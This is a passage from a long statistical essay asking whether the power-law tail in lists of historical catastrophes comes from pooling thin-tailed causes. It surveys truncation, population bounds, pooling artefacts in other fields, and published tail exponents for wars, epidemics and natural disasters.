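| Means | Weights | Slope, 1 to 10 | Slope, 10 to 100 | Slope, 100 to 1,000 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 0.901, 0.090, 0.009 | −1.01 | −1.10 | −3.9 | straight, then a plunge |
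| 1, 10, 100 | one third each | −0.25 | −0.54 | −3.9 | bends all the way |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 0.990, 0.0099, 0.0001 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.6 | a staircase |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | −1.56 | −9.8 | −98 | plunges almost at once |

All of these pools except the one with equal weights obey the rule for α = 1. In the staircase, the means are so far apart that one process has died out long before the next takes over. With means of 1, 2 and 4, the processes are so close together that the pool behaves much like a single exponential. Closely spaced processes can produce a straight line, but it takes more of them. Greiner and colleagues plot a pool of 12 processes with α = 1.5 and θ = 0.5. Their typical sizes span a factor of about 160, and the plot looks straight over a factor of 100.

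*Log-periodic oscillations as real-time signatures of hierarchical dynamics in proteins* (2023) finds about the same boundary when it fits power laws with regular bumps to sums of two or three exponentials in time. Timescales more than a factor of ten apart give clear bumps with the same spacing as the timescales, while closer ones look like a single exponential. The three-process example is right at this boundary, and the averages in the table hide its bumps. Between x = 1 and x = 100, the steepness of the curve varies between 0.7 and 1.4. Steeper lines have larger bumps. With the same means but weights chosen for α = 2, the steepness varies between about 1 and 3.

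In the α = 1 example, such bumps are too small to be a useful sign that a list pools separate causes. Midway between the tabulated points, S(x) is 11% to 15% below a straight line, and the larger dip would stand out by two standard errors only with about a thousand events. Bumps can also come from chance. *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* shows that a cumulative plot turns random noise into regular-looking oscillations around a power law, because each point includes all the events counted before it. These oscillations shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of data points.

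Engineers deliberately approximate power laws with short sums of exponentials, because exponentials make queues much easier to analyse. *Modeling and analysis of power-tail distributions via classical teletraffic methods* (2000) describes an algorithm that approximates a power-law tail to any desired accuracy and needs only a few exponentials for a good fit. *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* addresses how to use as few exponentials as possible, and how to handle the shortfall at the largest scale, where no larger exponential contributes. The three-process pool has the same shortfall, and at x = 100 it is already 20% below a line of slope −1 drawn from x = 10.

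A long, clean power law from a few unrelated causes of disaster would be a considerable coincidence, because the frequency of each cause would have to match the size of its disasters. Greiner and colleagues motivate such a match with a computer user who reruns a program with probability ½, each time with changes that double its running time. Frequencies and sizes match in this example because every large job started as a small one. Wars, famines and plagues sometimes cause one another, but a plague is not generally a famine that kept growing, so there is no comparable reason for their frequencies and sizes to match.

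Doubling the weight of one process in the pool changes the average slope over a tenfold range by at most 0.3. The exponent estimated from Steinhardt's 17 strict events has a standard error of the same size, so with a list that short, the weights could be wrong by a factor of two without anyone noticing.

### Strong, weak and false power laws

The statistician Richard Perline reached a similar diagnosis for many of the best-known power laws. Perline (2005), in *Strong, Weak and False Inverse Power Laws*, separates three situations:

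- A strong inverse power law fits the whole range of the quantity, down to the smallest values.
- A weak one fits only the upper part, but there it continues indefinitely.
- A false one appears when the largest observations from a distribution without a power-law tail happen to line up, as they can for the lognormal and its relatives.

A spurious power law can be either weak or false under these categories. The gamma mixture of exponentials counts as weak because it has a true power-law tail, although no process in it follows a power law. The pool of three exponentials counts as false. A single lognormal process can also produce a false power law without any pooling.

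According to Perline, false power laws are so common because of truncation, the practice of collecting only the largest cases. The economist Vilfredo Pareto based one of his income curves on British taxpayers who earned more than £150 in 1893–94. Perline estimates that there were about a million of them in a population of over 30 million, at a time when the average farm worker earned about £40. Felix Auerbach based his law of city sizes on the 94 largest German cities, although Germany also had roughly 100,000 villages.

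Perline's clearest example is a set of North American steel plants. Herbert Simon and Charles Bonini published the capacities of the ten largest in 1958, and the ten points fell near a straight line. Maurice Kendall used them as his first illustration of a power law in a presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society. Perline found the other 75 plants in an industry directory. When all 85 are plotted, the line clearly bends, and a lognormal fits every plant except the smallest.

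Steinhardt's line is similar, since it fits the strict set but fails once the smaller events are included. The parallel isn't exact, because the strict set also leaves out slow disasters, and because small disasters are more likely to be missing from the historical record than small steel plants are from a directory. But Perline points out that people notice the tallest building and seldom ask about the shortest, and any list of catastrophes is truncated in the same way by design.

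Truncation also changes the mix of causes. In the three-process pool, the smallest process contributes 90% of all events, 79% of those above x = 1 and 0.1% of those above x = 10. The mixing weights of a catastrophe list therefore depend on its cutoff. Wars make up 39% of Steinhardt's events above 0.1%, but only 4 of the 17 in the strict set.

Perline's simulations show how strong the effect can be. He drew samples of increasing size from a lognormal distribution and plotted only the top 1,000 values each time. The curve was clearly not a power law when he plotted all of a 1,000-value sample, but the top 1,000 of a million values were, for most practical purposes, indistinguishable from one. He got the same result with a mixture of three lognormals in nearly equal proportions. The mixtures tended to stay straight over a longer stretch of the tail than a single lognormal did, which is a concern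 for pooled lists because they are mixtures too.

A false power law can betray itself when the sample grows. For a lognormal, the standard approximation for the largest values gives

α ≈ √(2 ln n) / σ,

where n is the full sample size before truncation and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. (Perline plots size against rank, so his slopes are 1/α.) Going from a thousand to a million observations raises α by about 40%, while the α of a true power law stays the same. The formula is crude, though. For his million draws it gives 1.28, and the simulated value was 0.93. With historical disasters the test is hardly usable, since nobody can collect a thousand times as many.

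Perline estimates from a selection of examples that "many, but not all" of the classic cases are probably false power laws that come from finite mixtures. He has a good case for American incomes in the 1930s. The survey covered 729 subpopulations, and a mixture of lognormals fits the total, while a power law or a single lognormal does not. Wage data from England support him too, since the wages of full-time male manual workers are roughly lognormal when taken alone, and so are those of women. His other fits are weaker evidence, because he judges them by looking at the plots, and a mixture of three lognormals has eight adjustable numbers and can follow almost any smooth curve.

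He is just as firm that some power laws are real. Word frequencies give a rank-size slope close to −1 in any sample of text, and a false power law would not be so stable. For such cases he favours infinite mixtures with a hierarchical structure. In a model of incomes by Elliott Montroll and Michael Shlesinger, each level of society earns k times as much as the level below and has p times as many members, which gives α = −log p / log k. This is the same formula that Greiner and colleagues found, but here the hierarchy has an economic basis, because people at higher levels multiply their incomes by organising the work of others.

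### The population bound

Death tolls cannot exceed the world population, so even the infinite hierarchy has to end there. Strictly speaking, this limit makes the distribution of deaths from any process thin-tailed, so a power law for casualties can hold only over a limited range.

Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska, in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution*, note that many quantities with power-law tails have a natural upper bound, and derive estimators for that case. If the power law runs from x_min to a maximum H, the truncated curve is

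S(x) = (x^(−α) − H^(−α)) / (x_min^(−α) − H^(−α)).

With α = 1, x_min = 1% and H = 100% of the world population, as for Steinhardt's line, 9.1% of events exceed 10%, compared with 10% of events without the bound. The share above 50% is 1% compared with 2%, and the share above 90% is 0.11% compared with 1.1%. The bound therefore changes little in the range where there are data, but greatly reduces the share of near-extinction events, which people most want to forecast.

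Of the events above 1%, the unbounded line puts one in a hundred above 100%. This formula also assumes that those events should be removed and their probability spread over the smaller sizes, but one could just as well count each as an extinction. The bound doesn't favour either choice, and lists of past disasters can't settle it because none contains an extinction.

The maximum possible death toll has also risen over time. If the 13 million deaths in the An Lushan Rebellion were 4.6% of humanity, the world population was about 280 million. A disaster that killed 4% of today's 8 billion people would kill 320 million, more than were alive then. A list of absolute death tolls therefore pools events with very different maximum sizes. Dividing each toll by the world population at the time, as Steinhardt does, gives all of them the same maximum.

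The range from 1% to 100% of humanity spans only two powers of ten, and the pool of three exponentials stays nearly straight over that range. Even if the strict list included disasters of every possible size, a straight line through all of them could still come from three thin-tailed causes.

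## Pooling artefacts found in other fields

Only splitting the data can show whether pooling produced a particular line, and that requires a label on every event. In 1963 Proschan, a statistician at Boeing, studied the times between successive air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. Each failure was labelled with the airplane it came from.

For the fleet as a whole, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run since its last failure, as if the equipment improved with use. Proschan then analysed each airplane separately and found that the times between failures were exponential, which means that each airplane had a constant failure rate, but the rate differed from one airplane to another. Systems that had run for a long time were more likely to be on the reliable airplanes, so the pooled failure rate fell even though no system had improved.

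A falling failure rate is a weaker pattern than a power law, which requires the rate to fall as α/x. But the same pooling mistake makes disasters seem more likely to keep growing the larger they already are.

Pooling can even reverse a real trend. *Reversal of Increasing Failure Rates When Pooling Failure Data* (1994) gives two examples in which every component has a rapidly rising failure rate and the mixture has a falling one. An example with a power-law tail is easy to construct. Let each process have S(x) = e^(−λx²), so that its failure rate is 2λx and an event becomes more likely to stop as it grows. If λ follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the pool has

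S(x) = (1 + x²/b)^(−a).

The pooled distribution's failure rate rises until x = √b and then falls, and its tail is a power law with α = 2a. Pooling self-limiting disasters can therefore make them look self-reinforcing.

### Learning and forgetting

Psychologists have long described practice with a "power law of learning", in which the share of errors falls as a power of the time spent practising. Many have described forgetting in the same way. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) points out that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported exponential curves for individual learners in 2000. The power law could then come from averaging over people, so the relevant grouping variable is the participant.

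Murre and Chessa proved that averaging exponential learning curves can produce a power law. They assume that a student's chance of an error after study time t is e^(−μt), with a learning rate μ that varies between students. The average over many students is the same integral as for a pool of exponential processes, with study time in place of the death toll, so a gamma distribution of learning rates again gives a shifted power law. The average curve approaches 1/t if the learning rates follow either a uniform distribution that starts at zero or the positive half of a normal distribution. In their plots, three very different spreads of learning rates give average curves that differ visibly only at the beginning.

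The power law depends on the slowest learners. Suppose that an entrance test removes them and that the remaining learning rates are uniform between m and M. Murre and Chessa found no useful closed form for the limit in this case, but the average itself is simple:

(e^(−mt) − e^(−Mt)) / ((M − m)·t).

If M is much larger than m, the curve follows 1/t until t approaches 1/m and then falls exponentially. A pool of disasters behaves similarly when there is a largest typical size. An experiment that ends before t approaches 1/m would miss the exponential fall.

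Murre and Chessa also simulated small experiments, with 20 learning episodes and no noise. Every simulated participant had an exponential curve, but a power function fitted the average better than an exponential once there were more than a few participants. The simulations show how easily the artefact arises, but they don't split real data by participant. The evidence that individual learning curves are exponential comes from Heathcote and his co-authors. Murre and Chessa accept that power laws may also have other sources.

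Murre and Chessa's explanation can be tested against data on forgetting. A 2004 analysis of over 200 forgetting studies, most of which averaged across participants, found that 1/(1 + t) described the curves best. If averaging produced that curve, individual forgetting rates must follow an exponential distribution, and quite a few participants should forget little or nothing during the experiment. Murre and Chessa consider this plausible because laboratory studies often test memory after short intervals.

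Splitting the data by person might not go far enough, though. A student who learns a list of foreign words finds some easy and others hard, so even one student's curve is an average over words. A power law in that curve wouldn't show that the student learns any single word according to a power law. Murre and Chessa suggest that the same argument could also apply to the features that make up the memory of a word.

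### Aphids and mussels

Biologists have had a longer argument about animal movement. In a Lévy walk, the lengths of an animal's steps follow a power law, which produces clusters of short steps with longer steps between them. According to the review *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research*, this pattern reduces needless returns to places the animal has already searched, so natural selection may favour it. A power law in movement data would then be evidence of an evolved search strategy, so it matters whether individual animals follow the power law or whether it results from pooling their data.

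The power law reported for walking aphids seems to come from pooling individuals that move differently. *Evidence for intermittency and a truncated power law*, an earlier analysis of 65,068 data points, described a power law with a cutoff. Petrovskii, Mashanova and Jansen (2011) examined the paths of individual black bean aphids in *Variation in individual walking behaviour creates the impression of a Lévy flight*. They concluded that each aphid moves much like an ordinary random walker, and that the pooled data have a fat tail because some aphids move much farther than others.

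In the talk slides *A Tale of Two Tails*, which reproduce part of the paper, Petrovskii (2011) shows how they checked whether pooling different aphids had produced the fat tail. They divided the duration of each "bout", a period in which an aphid keeps moving, by the average for the same track, then pooled the rescaled values. The tail should survive this rescaling if every aphid had the same fat-tailed distribution, but the pool should become exponential if each aphid had an exponential distribution with its own mean. The rescaled pool was exponential.

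However, rescaling can itself thin a tail. In a track with n bouts, no bout can last more than n times the track's average, so a set of short tracks would look thin-tailed whatever the aphids did. Comparing how likely the data are under each explanation gives stronger evidence. When tracks are short, this method tends to err the other way, towards fat-tailed individuals, but it still favoured exponential ones for tracks of at least five bouts.

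The labels also let Petrovskii measure how the typical scale varies between individuals, which is usually assumed. A stretched exponential fits the aphids' average bout durations with R² = 0.999, compared with 0.907 for an exponential and 0.881 for a power law, though part of that advantage comes from an extra adjustable parameter. If the fit is right, the spread of scales does not meet Powers and Xu's condition, and the pool has no true power-law tail. Petrovskii's model has no such tail either, because it assumes that individuals' decay rates have a smallest value above zero, which makes the pool look like a power law with a cutoff.

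The slides also include measurements from 17 nematodes. Their diffusion coefficients, which measure how quickly each animal moves away from its starting point, are consistent with a gamma distribution. Because the gamma distribution describes the coefficients themselves and not their inverses, it doesn't lead to a power law. Petrovskii's formulas give distances with a roughly exponential tail, which is still heavier than the tail of the normal curve for identical animals.

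*Lévy Walks Evolve Through Interaction Between Movement and Environmental Complexity* (de Jager, Weissing and colleagues, 2011) reported that mussels move in Lévy walks while young mussel beds form their regular patterns. Jansen and colleagues objected that a sum of three exponentials describes the step lengths better than a power law. In their reply, de Jager, Weissing and colleagues (2012) agreed that a composite model fits the data better, but held that this didn't affect their main point about the feedback between movement and surroundings.

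Separating the data by individual worked for aphids but doesn't work for mussels. Reynolds (2014) reports in *Mussels realize Weierstrassian Lévy walks as composite correlated random walks* that de Jager and her co-authors checked whether different mussels had different exponential walks, and found that such walks fitted the individual tracks very poorly. The mixture seems to exist within each mussel. Changes in the surroundings can't easily explain it, since the tank was bare and uniform.

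Reynolds gives the three fitted components:

| Average step | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| 0.28 mm | 86.7% |
| 1.5 mm | 9.9% |
| 14.5 mm | 3.4% |

These numbers come from real animals and give a distribution much like the pool of three exponentials with α = 1. The share of steps longer than x falls by a factor of 10 between 0.28 and 2.8 mm, by a factor of about 9 between 2.8 and 28 mm, and by a factor of more than 10 million between 28 and 280 mm.

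Reynolds thinks the straight part arose because evolution gave mussels three kinds of movement whose frequencies and lengths approximate a Lévy walk over the distances that matter to them. He uses the same rule as Greiner and colleagues, with one constant factor for the lengths and another for the frequencies. The share of the shortest steps and the average length of the middle ones determine the two factors, which leaves two predictions to test. The middle component should make up 11% of steps, close to the observed 9.9%. The longest steps should average 29 times the length of the shortest, but they actually average 51 times. Reynolds suggests that the third component compensates for a missing fourth, though he calls this speculative. Only one of the two predictions was close, which is weak support for his conclusion that the match is unlikely to be chance.

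Jansen and colleagues explain the apparent power law in mussel movements as a mixture of three kinds of "step". The shortest come from mussels that stayed put, plus measurement error. The middle ones come from mussels that moved their shells without going anywhere, and only the longest are real displacements. Reynolds objects that this doesn't explain why the components have the frequencies they do. The objection is fair, but if the match to a power law is coincidental, those frequencies don't need a biological explanation. Recording what the mussel was doing during each step would help to decide between the two views.

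### Losses at six banks

A power law sometimes remains after pooled data are separated. Banks lose money through fraud, workplace accidents, processing errors and disputes with clients, and regulators call these operational losses. In 2002 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, asked banks to report every such loss above €10,000 from the previous year, and 89 banks reported 47,269 losses. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007) selected six banks with relatively complete records and analysed each separately.

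The regulators' form assigned every loss to one of seven event types, so the label was already there. If thin-tailed event types with different typical sizes had produced the pooled lines, the separate curves should have bent sharply downward. Many were straight. The generalized Pareto fits, converted to α, look like this:

| Losses | Banks | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|
| All event types together | 6 | 0.78 to 1.15 |
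| Clients, products and business practices | 3 | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Internal fraud | 4 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 6 | 0.70 to 1.41 |
| External fraud | 6 | 0.85 to 1.59 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 4 | 2.0 to 2.4 at three banks, thin-tailed at one |

Three of the five event types have fitted tails about as heavy as the pool's, or heavier. The event types also rank in a fairly stable order from bank to bank, which would be surprising if the exponents were mostly noise. Client disputes are among the heaviest-tailed losses wherever there are enough of them to plot, and employment losses are always among the thinnest-tailed.

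The goodness-of-fit tests also indicate that the individual event types are not exponential. At the 5% level, the exponential passes in only one of the table's 23 combinations of a bank and an event type, while the generalized Pareto passes in 18 and the lognormal in 15.

The lognormal fits nearly as well, so the bank data show that the separate tails are heavier than exponential, but not that they are power laws. De Fontnouvelle and his colleagues also distrust their own fits, many of which imply an infinite average loss. When they used only the largest losses and corrected for small-sample bias, they got values between about 1.2 and 2.0 for the six banks, with all event types pooled. A more general estimator couldn't rule out a tail that isn't a power law at any of the banks.

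They also tested whether all event types at a bank share one exponent. The test sometimes rejected this when it used close to 200 of the largest losses, but not when it used the smaller numbers they considered more reliable. They attribute the failure to reject to a lack of large losses and do not take it as evidence that the exponents are equal. So the split doesn't clearly justify pooling the event types either.

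The choice of curve affects how much capital a bank must hold to cover its operational losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. For the median bank in one of their simulations, this was 0.468% of its assets with a Pareto tail, almost seven times the 0.070% with a lognormal one.

The event types may also pool different kinds of loss. Internal fraud, for example, ranges from a clerk who steals from the till to a trader who hides enormous losses. Finer categories might break up some of these lines, but the data came from a single year, so further splitting would have left very few large losses in each group.

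### Words, microbes and LEGO sets

Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico (2026) present a broader contrary case in *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*, a July preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They studied collections of countable parts, including words in books and scientific papers, microbes in soil and the human gut, bricks in LEGO sets, trading volumes of stocks and the activity of genes. They examined how abundance is distributed within each sample, or single collection. For a book, this means how many different words occur more than x times.

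In most datasets, a heavy-tailed curve best described more than 80% of the individual samples, and the exponents within a dataset stayed close to a typical value. The exponent α was about 1 for texts and between 0.5 and 1 for microbes. When Allegri and his co-authors combined the samples, the pooled data had roughly the same exponent.

The theory of finite mixtures predicts this, and the combined curves include only samples that had passed the test for a heavy tail. The result for single samples is therefore the informative one.

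Even so, whether the power law survives depends on how the data are split. In the model that Allegri and colleagues use, each word has an underlying rate in a given book, and the number of times it appears follows a Poisson distribution around that rate. The Poisson distribution is thin-tailed, so the power law comes from the spread of rates across words, some of which are enormously more common than others. Splitting the data by book preserves the power law, but the counts of a single word at a fixed rate would not follow one. The preprint doesn't explain why the rates vary so much.

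The same preprint also found an artefact. Taylor's law, first described in ecology, holds that the variance of a count grows as a power of its mean, usually with an exponent between 1 and 2. Researchers normally plot all components of a system together to show this. Allegri and colleagues argue that each component instead follows

variance = m + Ω·m²,

where m is its mean count and Ω measures how much its true abundance varies between samples. For a small mean the variance grows in proportion to m, and for a large one in proportion to m². The switch happens around m = 1/Ω. Since Ω differs between components, a plot that contains all of them blurs the switch into an apparent power law with an exponent somewhere between 1 and 2.

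To check this, they had to sort the components by Ω, which no dataset records, so they calculated it from the counts. If they had tested the formula on the same data they used to calculate Ω, every component would have fallen exactly on its own curve by construction. So they split the samples in half, grouped the components using one half and refitted the curve in the other. The values of Ω agreed well in every kind of data except gene activity, for which an ordinary power law also fitted better. They suspect that differences between donors, laboratory batches and cell types cause the exception.

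### Which labels make the line disappear

The pattern disappeared when the label identified something with its own scale, such as an airplane or an aphid. Each airplane had repeated failures, under conditions similar enough for Proschan to measure its failure rate. Internal fraud, one of a bank's event types, has no typical size in the way that an aphid has a typical bout, and a book contains both very rare and very common words. Splitting by event type or book therefore leaves most of the variation in scale inside the groups, and most of the line remains.

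Comparing the groups' typical sizes is therefore a quick check on any proposed explanation by pooling. Thin-tailed groups can produce a line across a factor of 100 only if their typical sizes differ by a roughly similar factor. For the mussels, the largest average is about 50 times the smallest. If the groups' median sizes differ by only a factor of two or three, pooling them didn't create the line, although pooling within the groups still might have.

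The label used to split the data also must not be based on the sizes. Someone who sorted catastrophes into small, medium and large would find no heavy tail in any group, but only because the two lower groups have a maximum size and the top group has few members. An airplane's identity meets this requirement because it doesn't depend on how long the air conditioning ran. The cause of a disaster mostly meets it too, except where historians classify events partly by death toll.

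Separating events by type helps little when some types have too few events. A regional earthquake record pools many faults, and the energies released follow a power law over a wide range. The seismologist Steven Wesnousky argued in 1994 that an individual fault may instead tend to produce earthquakes of one characteristic size, in which case the regional power law would reflect the range of fault sizes. Other seismologists dispute this. Nobody doubts that it makes sense to separate earthquakes by fault, but large earthquakes on the same fault can be centuries apart, and instrumental records go back little more than a century. River floods pose a similar problem. Snowmelt, rain and tropical storms can all flood the same river, and the rarest of the three may cause the largest floods but account for only a handful of events in the record.

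Lists of catastrophes are labelled by cause, and "famine" is more like a bank's event type than like an airplane. It covers events of many scales in societies that had little in common, and no single society has had enough famines to measure its distribution separately. Even if the power-law line persists within one cause, that cause may still be a pool. If the line disappeared when the data were split by cause, that would be better evidence for pooling, as long as each cause still had enough events for a line to be visible.

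## Tail exponents of wars, epidemics, famines and natural disasters taken separately

The simplest way to check whether pooling thin-tailed causes produced the heavy tail is to fit wars, epidemics and earthquakes separately. If it did, the separate tails should be much thinner than the pooled one. Most published exponents for wars, epidemics, earthquakes and storms lie between 0.3 and 0.7, which means heavier tails than Steinhardt's pooled line, where α = 1. Famines may be an exception, but hardly anyone seems to have measured their tail.

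*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) makes the broadest comparison, using conflict deaths from the Correlates of War project, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), and disaster deaths from the international database EM-DAT. The exponents were close to each other, and Chatterjee and Chakrabarti suggest that wars and natural disasters may have similar mechanisms.

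Other studies examine one cause in more detail. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) covers wars between states. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018) uses Peter Brecke's catalogue of conflicts. For epidemics, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyses 72 outbreaks from a separate list by Cirillo and Taleb. Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled their own list for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021).

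| Events | Period | Events in the fitted range | α | Standard error | Rival fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | 1823–2003 | at most 95 | 0.53 | at least 0.05 | other heavy-tailed curves fit about as well |
| Wars of all kinds (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1816–2007 | those above 3,000 deaths, out of 662 | 0.63 | 0.03 | none |
| Conflicts, PRIO (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1946–2008 | those above 1,000 deaths, out of 1,957 | 0.54 | 0.06 | none |
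| Battle deaths, UCDP (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1989–2014 | those above 1,000 deaths, out of 1,306 | 0.64 | 0.07 | none |
| Conflicts, soldiers and civilians (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1–2015 | 331 above 25,000 deaths, out of 565 | 0.67 | 0.05 | exponential, as a special case of the fitted curve |
| Brecke's conflicts (Martelloni and colleagues) | 1400–2000 | about 1,200 in the catalogue | 0.60 in the middle, 1.12 in the far tail | – | lognormal fits best overall |
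| Epidemics (Corral) | 429 BC–2020 | 43 above 33,100 deaths, out of 72 | 0.34 | 0.05 | truncated lognormal fits all 72 |
| Epidemics, by yearly death rate (Marani and colleagues) | 1600–1945 | 151 out of 395 | 0.71 | – | exponential, as a special case of the fitted curve |
| Earthquakes (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1900–2013 | those above 1,000 deaths, out of 912 | 0.51 | 0.05 | none |
| Storms (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1900–2013 | those above 100 deaths, out of 2,653 | 0.65 | 0.03 | none |
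| Wildfires (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1900–2013 | those above 50 deaths, out of 146 | 0.51 | 0.01 | none |
| Miscellaneous accidents (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1900–2013 | those above 100 deaths, out of 1,062 | 0.81 | 0.12 | none |
| All disasters pooled, without wars (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1900–2013 | those above 5,000 deaths, out of 16,295 | 0.48 | 0.03 | none |
| Exponents collected by Hanson | published by 2007 | – | wars 0.41, earthquakes 0.41, hurricanes 0.58, measles and whooping cough 0.26, floods 1.35, tornadoes 1.4, terrorist attacks 1.4 | – | – |

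The standard errors for Clauset and Corral come from the formula α/√n. The standard error for wildfires can't be right. The 146 wildfires killed 3,665 people in total, so at most 73 of them can have killed more than 50 people, and 73 events give a standard error of at least 0.06.

### Heavy tails within a single cause

Many of these exponents are weaker evidence for a power law than they appear. Corral points out that the maximum-likelihood formula gives a positive α for any data, including data from an exponential distribution. An exponent of 0.5 from that formula therefore doesn't show that the data follow a power law.

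A generalized Pareto fit can show that a tail is thin, because ξ = 0 gives an exponential. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12, which puts it about twelve standard errors above zero. They also ran 100,000 trials that randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above their threshold, and in more than 99% of them α stayed below 1. Restricting the data to the years since 1500 raises α only from 0.67 to 0.71.

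The size of China's Three Kingdoms war also shows that wars don't come from a single exponential process. It is the deadliest conflict on the list relative to world population, having killed about 19% of humanity. That corresponds to 1.35 billion people in 2015, or 76 times the average for the rescaled conflicts above the threshold. In a single exponential process, an event that far above the average has a probability of about one in 10^33.

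The limit set by world population doesn't change this conclusion. Cirillo and Taleb replace each rescaled death toll Y by

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world population, 7.2 billion in their data. A toll of 1% of humanity barely moves, 19% becomes about 21%, 50% becomes 69%, and 100% becomes infinite. The estimate of ξ hardly changes, from 1.587 for Y to 1.592 for Z, because no recorded war comes near the limit.

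The fitted mean is finite only because deaths are capped at the world population. For conflicts above a threshold equivalent to 145,000 deaths today, the recorded mean is 17.7 million deaths and the fitted mean is 36.9 million. The difference comes from the fitted shape of the tail, not from any recorded war. With a world population of 9 billion, the fitted mean would be 40.4 million.

It is still unclear whether epidemic death tolls follow a power law or a lognormal. Corral's estimate of the exponent α rises from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,100 deaths to 0.45 for those with more than about 360,000, and exceeds 1 at the highest thresholds, where few epidemics remain. A true power law would give roughly the same α at every threshold. A lognormal cut off below 1,000 deaths fits all 72 epidemics, and its expected exponent rises with the threshold in the same way.

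Corral also ran a test that rejects the power law in favour of the lognormal once the sample extends below the 21 largest epidemics. Those 21 pass as a power law, but so do the largest events in samples he simulated from a lognormal. In these simulated samples of 72 events, the number of largest events that passed ranged from 3 to 68 and averaged 23.

The rising exponent could have other causes too. The Black Death killed roughly a third of humanity, so the limit on deaths may already steepen the last part of the curve. The list is also missing many smaller epidemics. Only two of its 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths began before 1813, and Corral names ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each that aren't on it. Leaving out small events flattens the lower part of the curve, so 0.34 may be too low.

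The curve of death tolls for Brecke's conflicts bends in the same direction. Martelloni and colleagues get a slope of 0.60 in the middle of the range and 1.12 among the largest conflicts, while a lognormal fits the whole curve best. When they divide the tolls by world population, they prefer a power law with α = 0.89. But they fit cumulative curves by least squares, a method that Newman warned against and that gives nearly every smooth curve an excellent score. Their fits are evidence of a bend in the raw tolls, but they don't reliably show which distribution fits best.

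A lognormal tail would still be very heavy. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, Corral's fitted lognormal gives an expected total of 109 million deaths. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million averaged 21 million. A power law with an exponent below 1 would make the expected total infinite. Whichever curve is right, epidemics and wars each have heavy tails when taken separately, so pooling can't be the only source of the heavy tail in a list like Steinhardt's.

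The low exponents don't show that single causes have heavier tails than his pool, because they mostly describe disasters far smaller than the ones his line is based on. Most of these fits start at a few thousand or tens of thousands of deaths, whereas 1% of today's population is 80 million people. The slope steepens with size for both epidemics and Brecke's conflicts, so a slope of 0.4 or 0.6 among smaller disasters is compatible with a slope of 1 among the largest.

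### Natural disasters and famines

In EM-DAT, the pooled disasters have an exponent of 0.48, compared with 0.51 for earthquakes and 0.65 for storms. These similar values are only weak evidence that pooling has little effect, because the four types of disaster that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti fitted separately account for just 4.0 million of the 38.5 million deaths. Most of the remaining deaths come from floods, droughts, epidemics and other causes, whose tails they didn't fit. The pool's low exponent could come from one very heavy-tailed cause or from a mixture of thinner-tailed ones, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

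The exponents in Hanson's collection vary more. Floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks have exponents of about 1.4, which implies a finite mean. He considers such disasters much less likely to cause a social collapse. If pooled with wars, they would contribute many small events and almost none of the largest. He notes that others dispute whether a power law describes disasters better than a lognormal. The exponents can also vary over time. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite an analysis of terrorist attacks in which α is 1.4 to 1.5 for 1968–2005 as a whole but between 0.75 and 1.75 over shorter periods.

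Hanson also noticed that a hazard's exponent depends on how one measures its size. Earthquakes have an exponent of about 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths. For hurricanes, he gives about 1 for energy, 0.98 for financial losses and 0.58 for deaths. Large disasters therefore kill more people than one would expect from their energy. He thinks this may, but need not, reflect social collapse after the initial shock.

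Pooling is another possible explanation, because earthquakes of equal energy can strike empty deserts or crowded cities, but it doesn't account for the whole difference if location is independent of energy. When two independent quantities have power-law tails, their product has the smaller of the two exponents. To get 0.41 for deaths, the number of people exposed would need an exponent of 0.41, but the exponents that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite for city sizes are between 0.8 and 1.2.

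Famines are the largest gap, as there seems to be no published tail exponent for them alone, although they make up a third of Steinhardt's list of 85. A crude estimate is possible from his strict set, in which all eight famines killed between 1.2% and 1.7% of the world population. The maximum-likelihood formula, with a minimum of 1%, must therefore give an α between 1.9 and 5.5, with a standard error of about a third of the estimate. Even 1.9 is well above nearly every exponent in the table.

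Eight famines are too few to establish a thin tail, particularly since Steinhardt's ten-year limit excludes longer ones. But they are the only sign that a major cause of mass death has a much thinner tail than the pool, and they matter for his line because they are nearly half of its events. The drought records in EM-DAT would be a good place to look for better evidence, since drought kills mainly through famine.

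### Epidemics as a pool

A proponent of the pooling explanation can reply that the split by cause was too coarse. "Epidemic" covers plague, smallpox, cholera and influenza, which spread differently and kill very different shares of those infected, so a heavy tail among epidemics could come from pooling diseases.

Marani and colleagues take the opposite view. They measure an epidemic by its intensity, which is its deaths divided by the world population and by its duration in years. Intensity has no upper limit, so they don't need a correction for population. They left out epidemics ended by vaccines or effective treatments, and for that reason stopped in 1945. The remaining intensities follow one generalized Pareto curve over almost four orders of magnitude, and Marani and colleagues conclude that the curve holds regardless of the pathogen.

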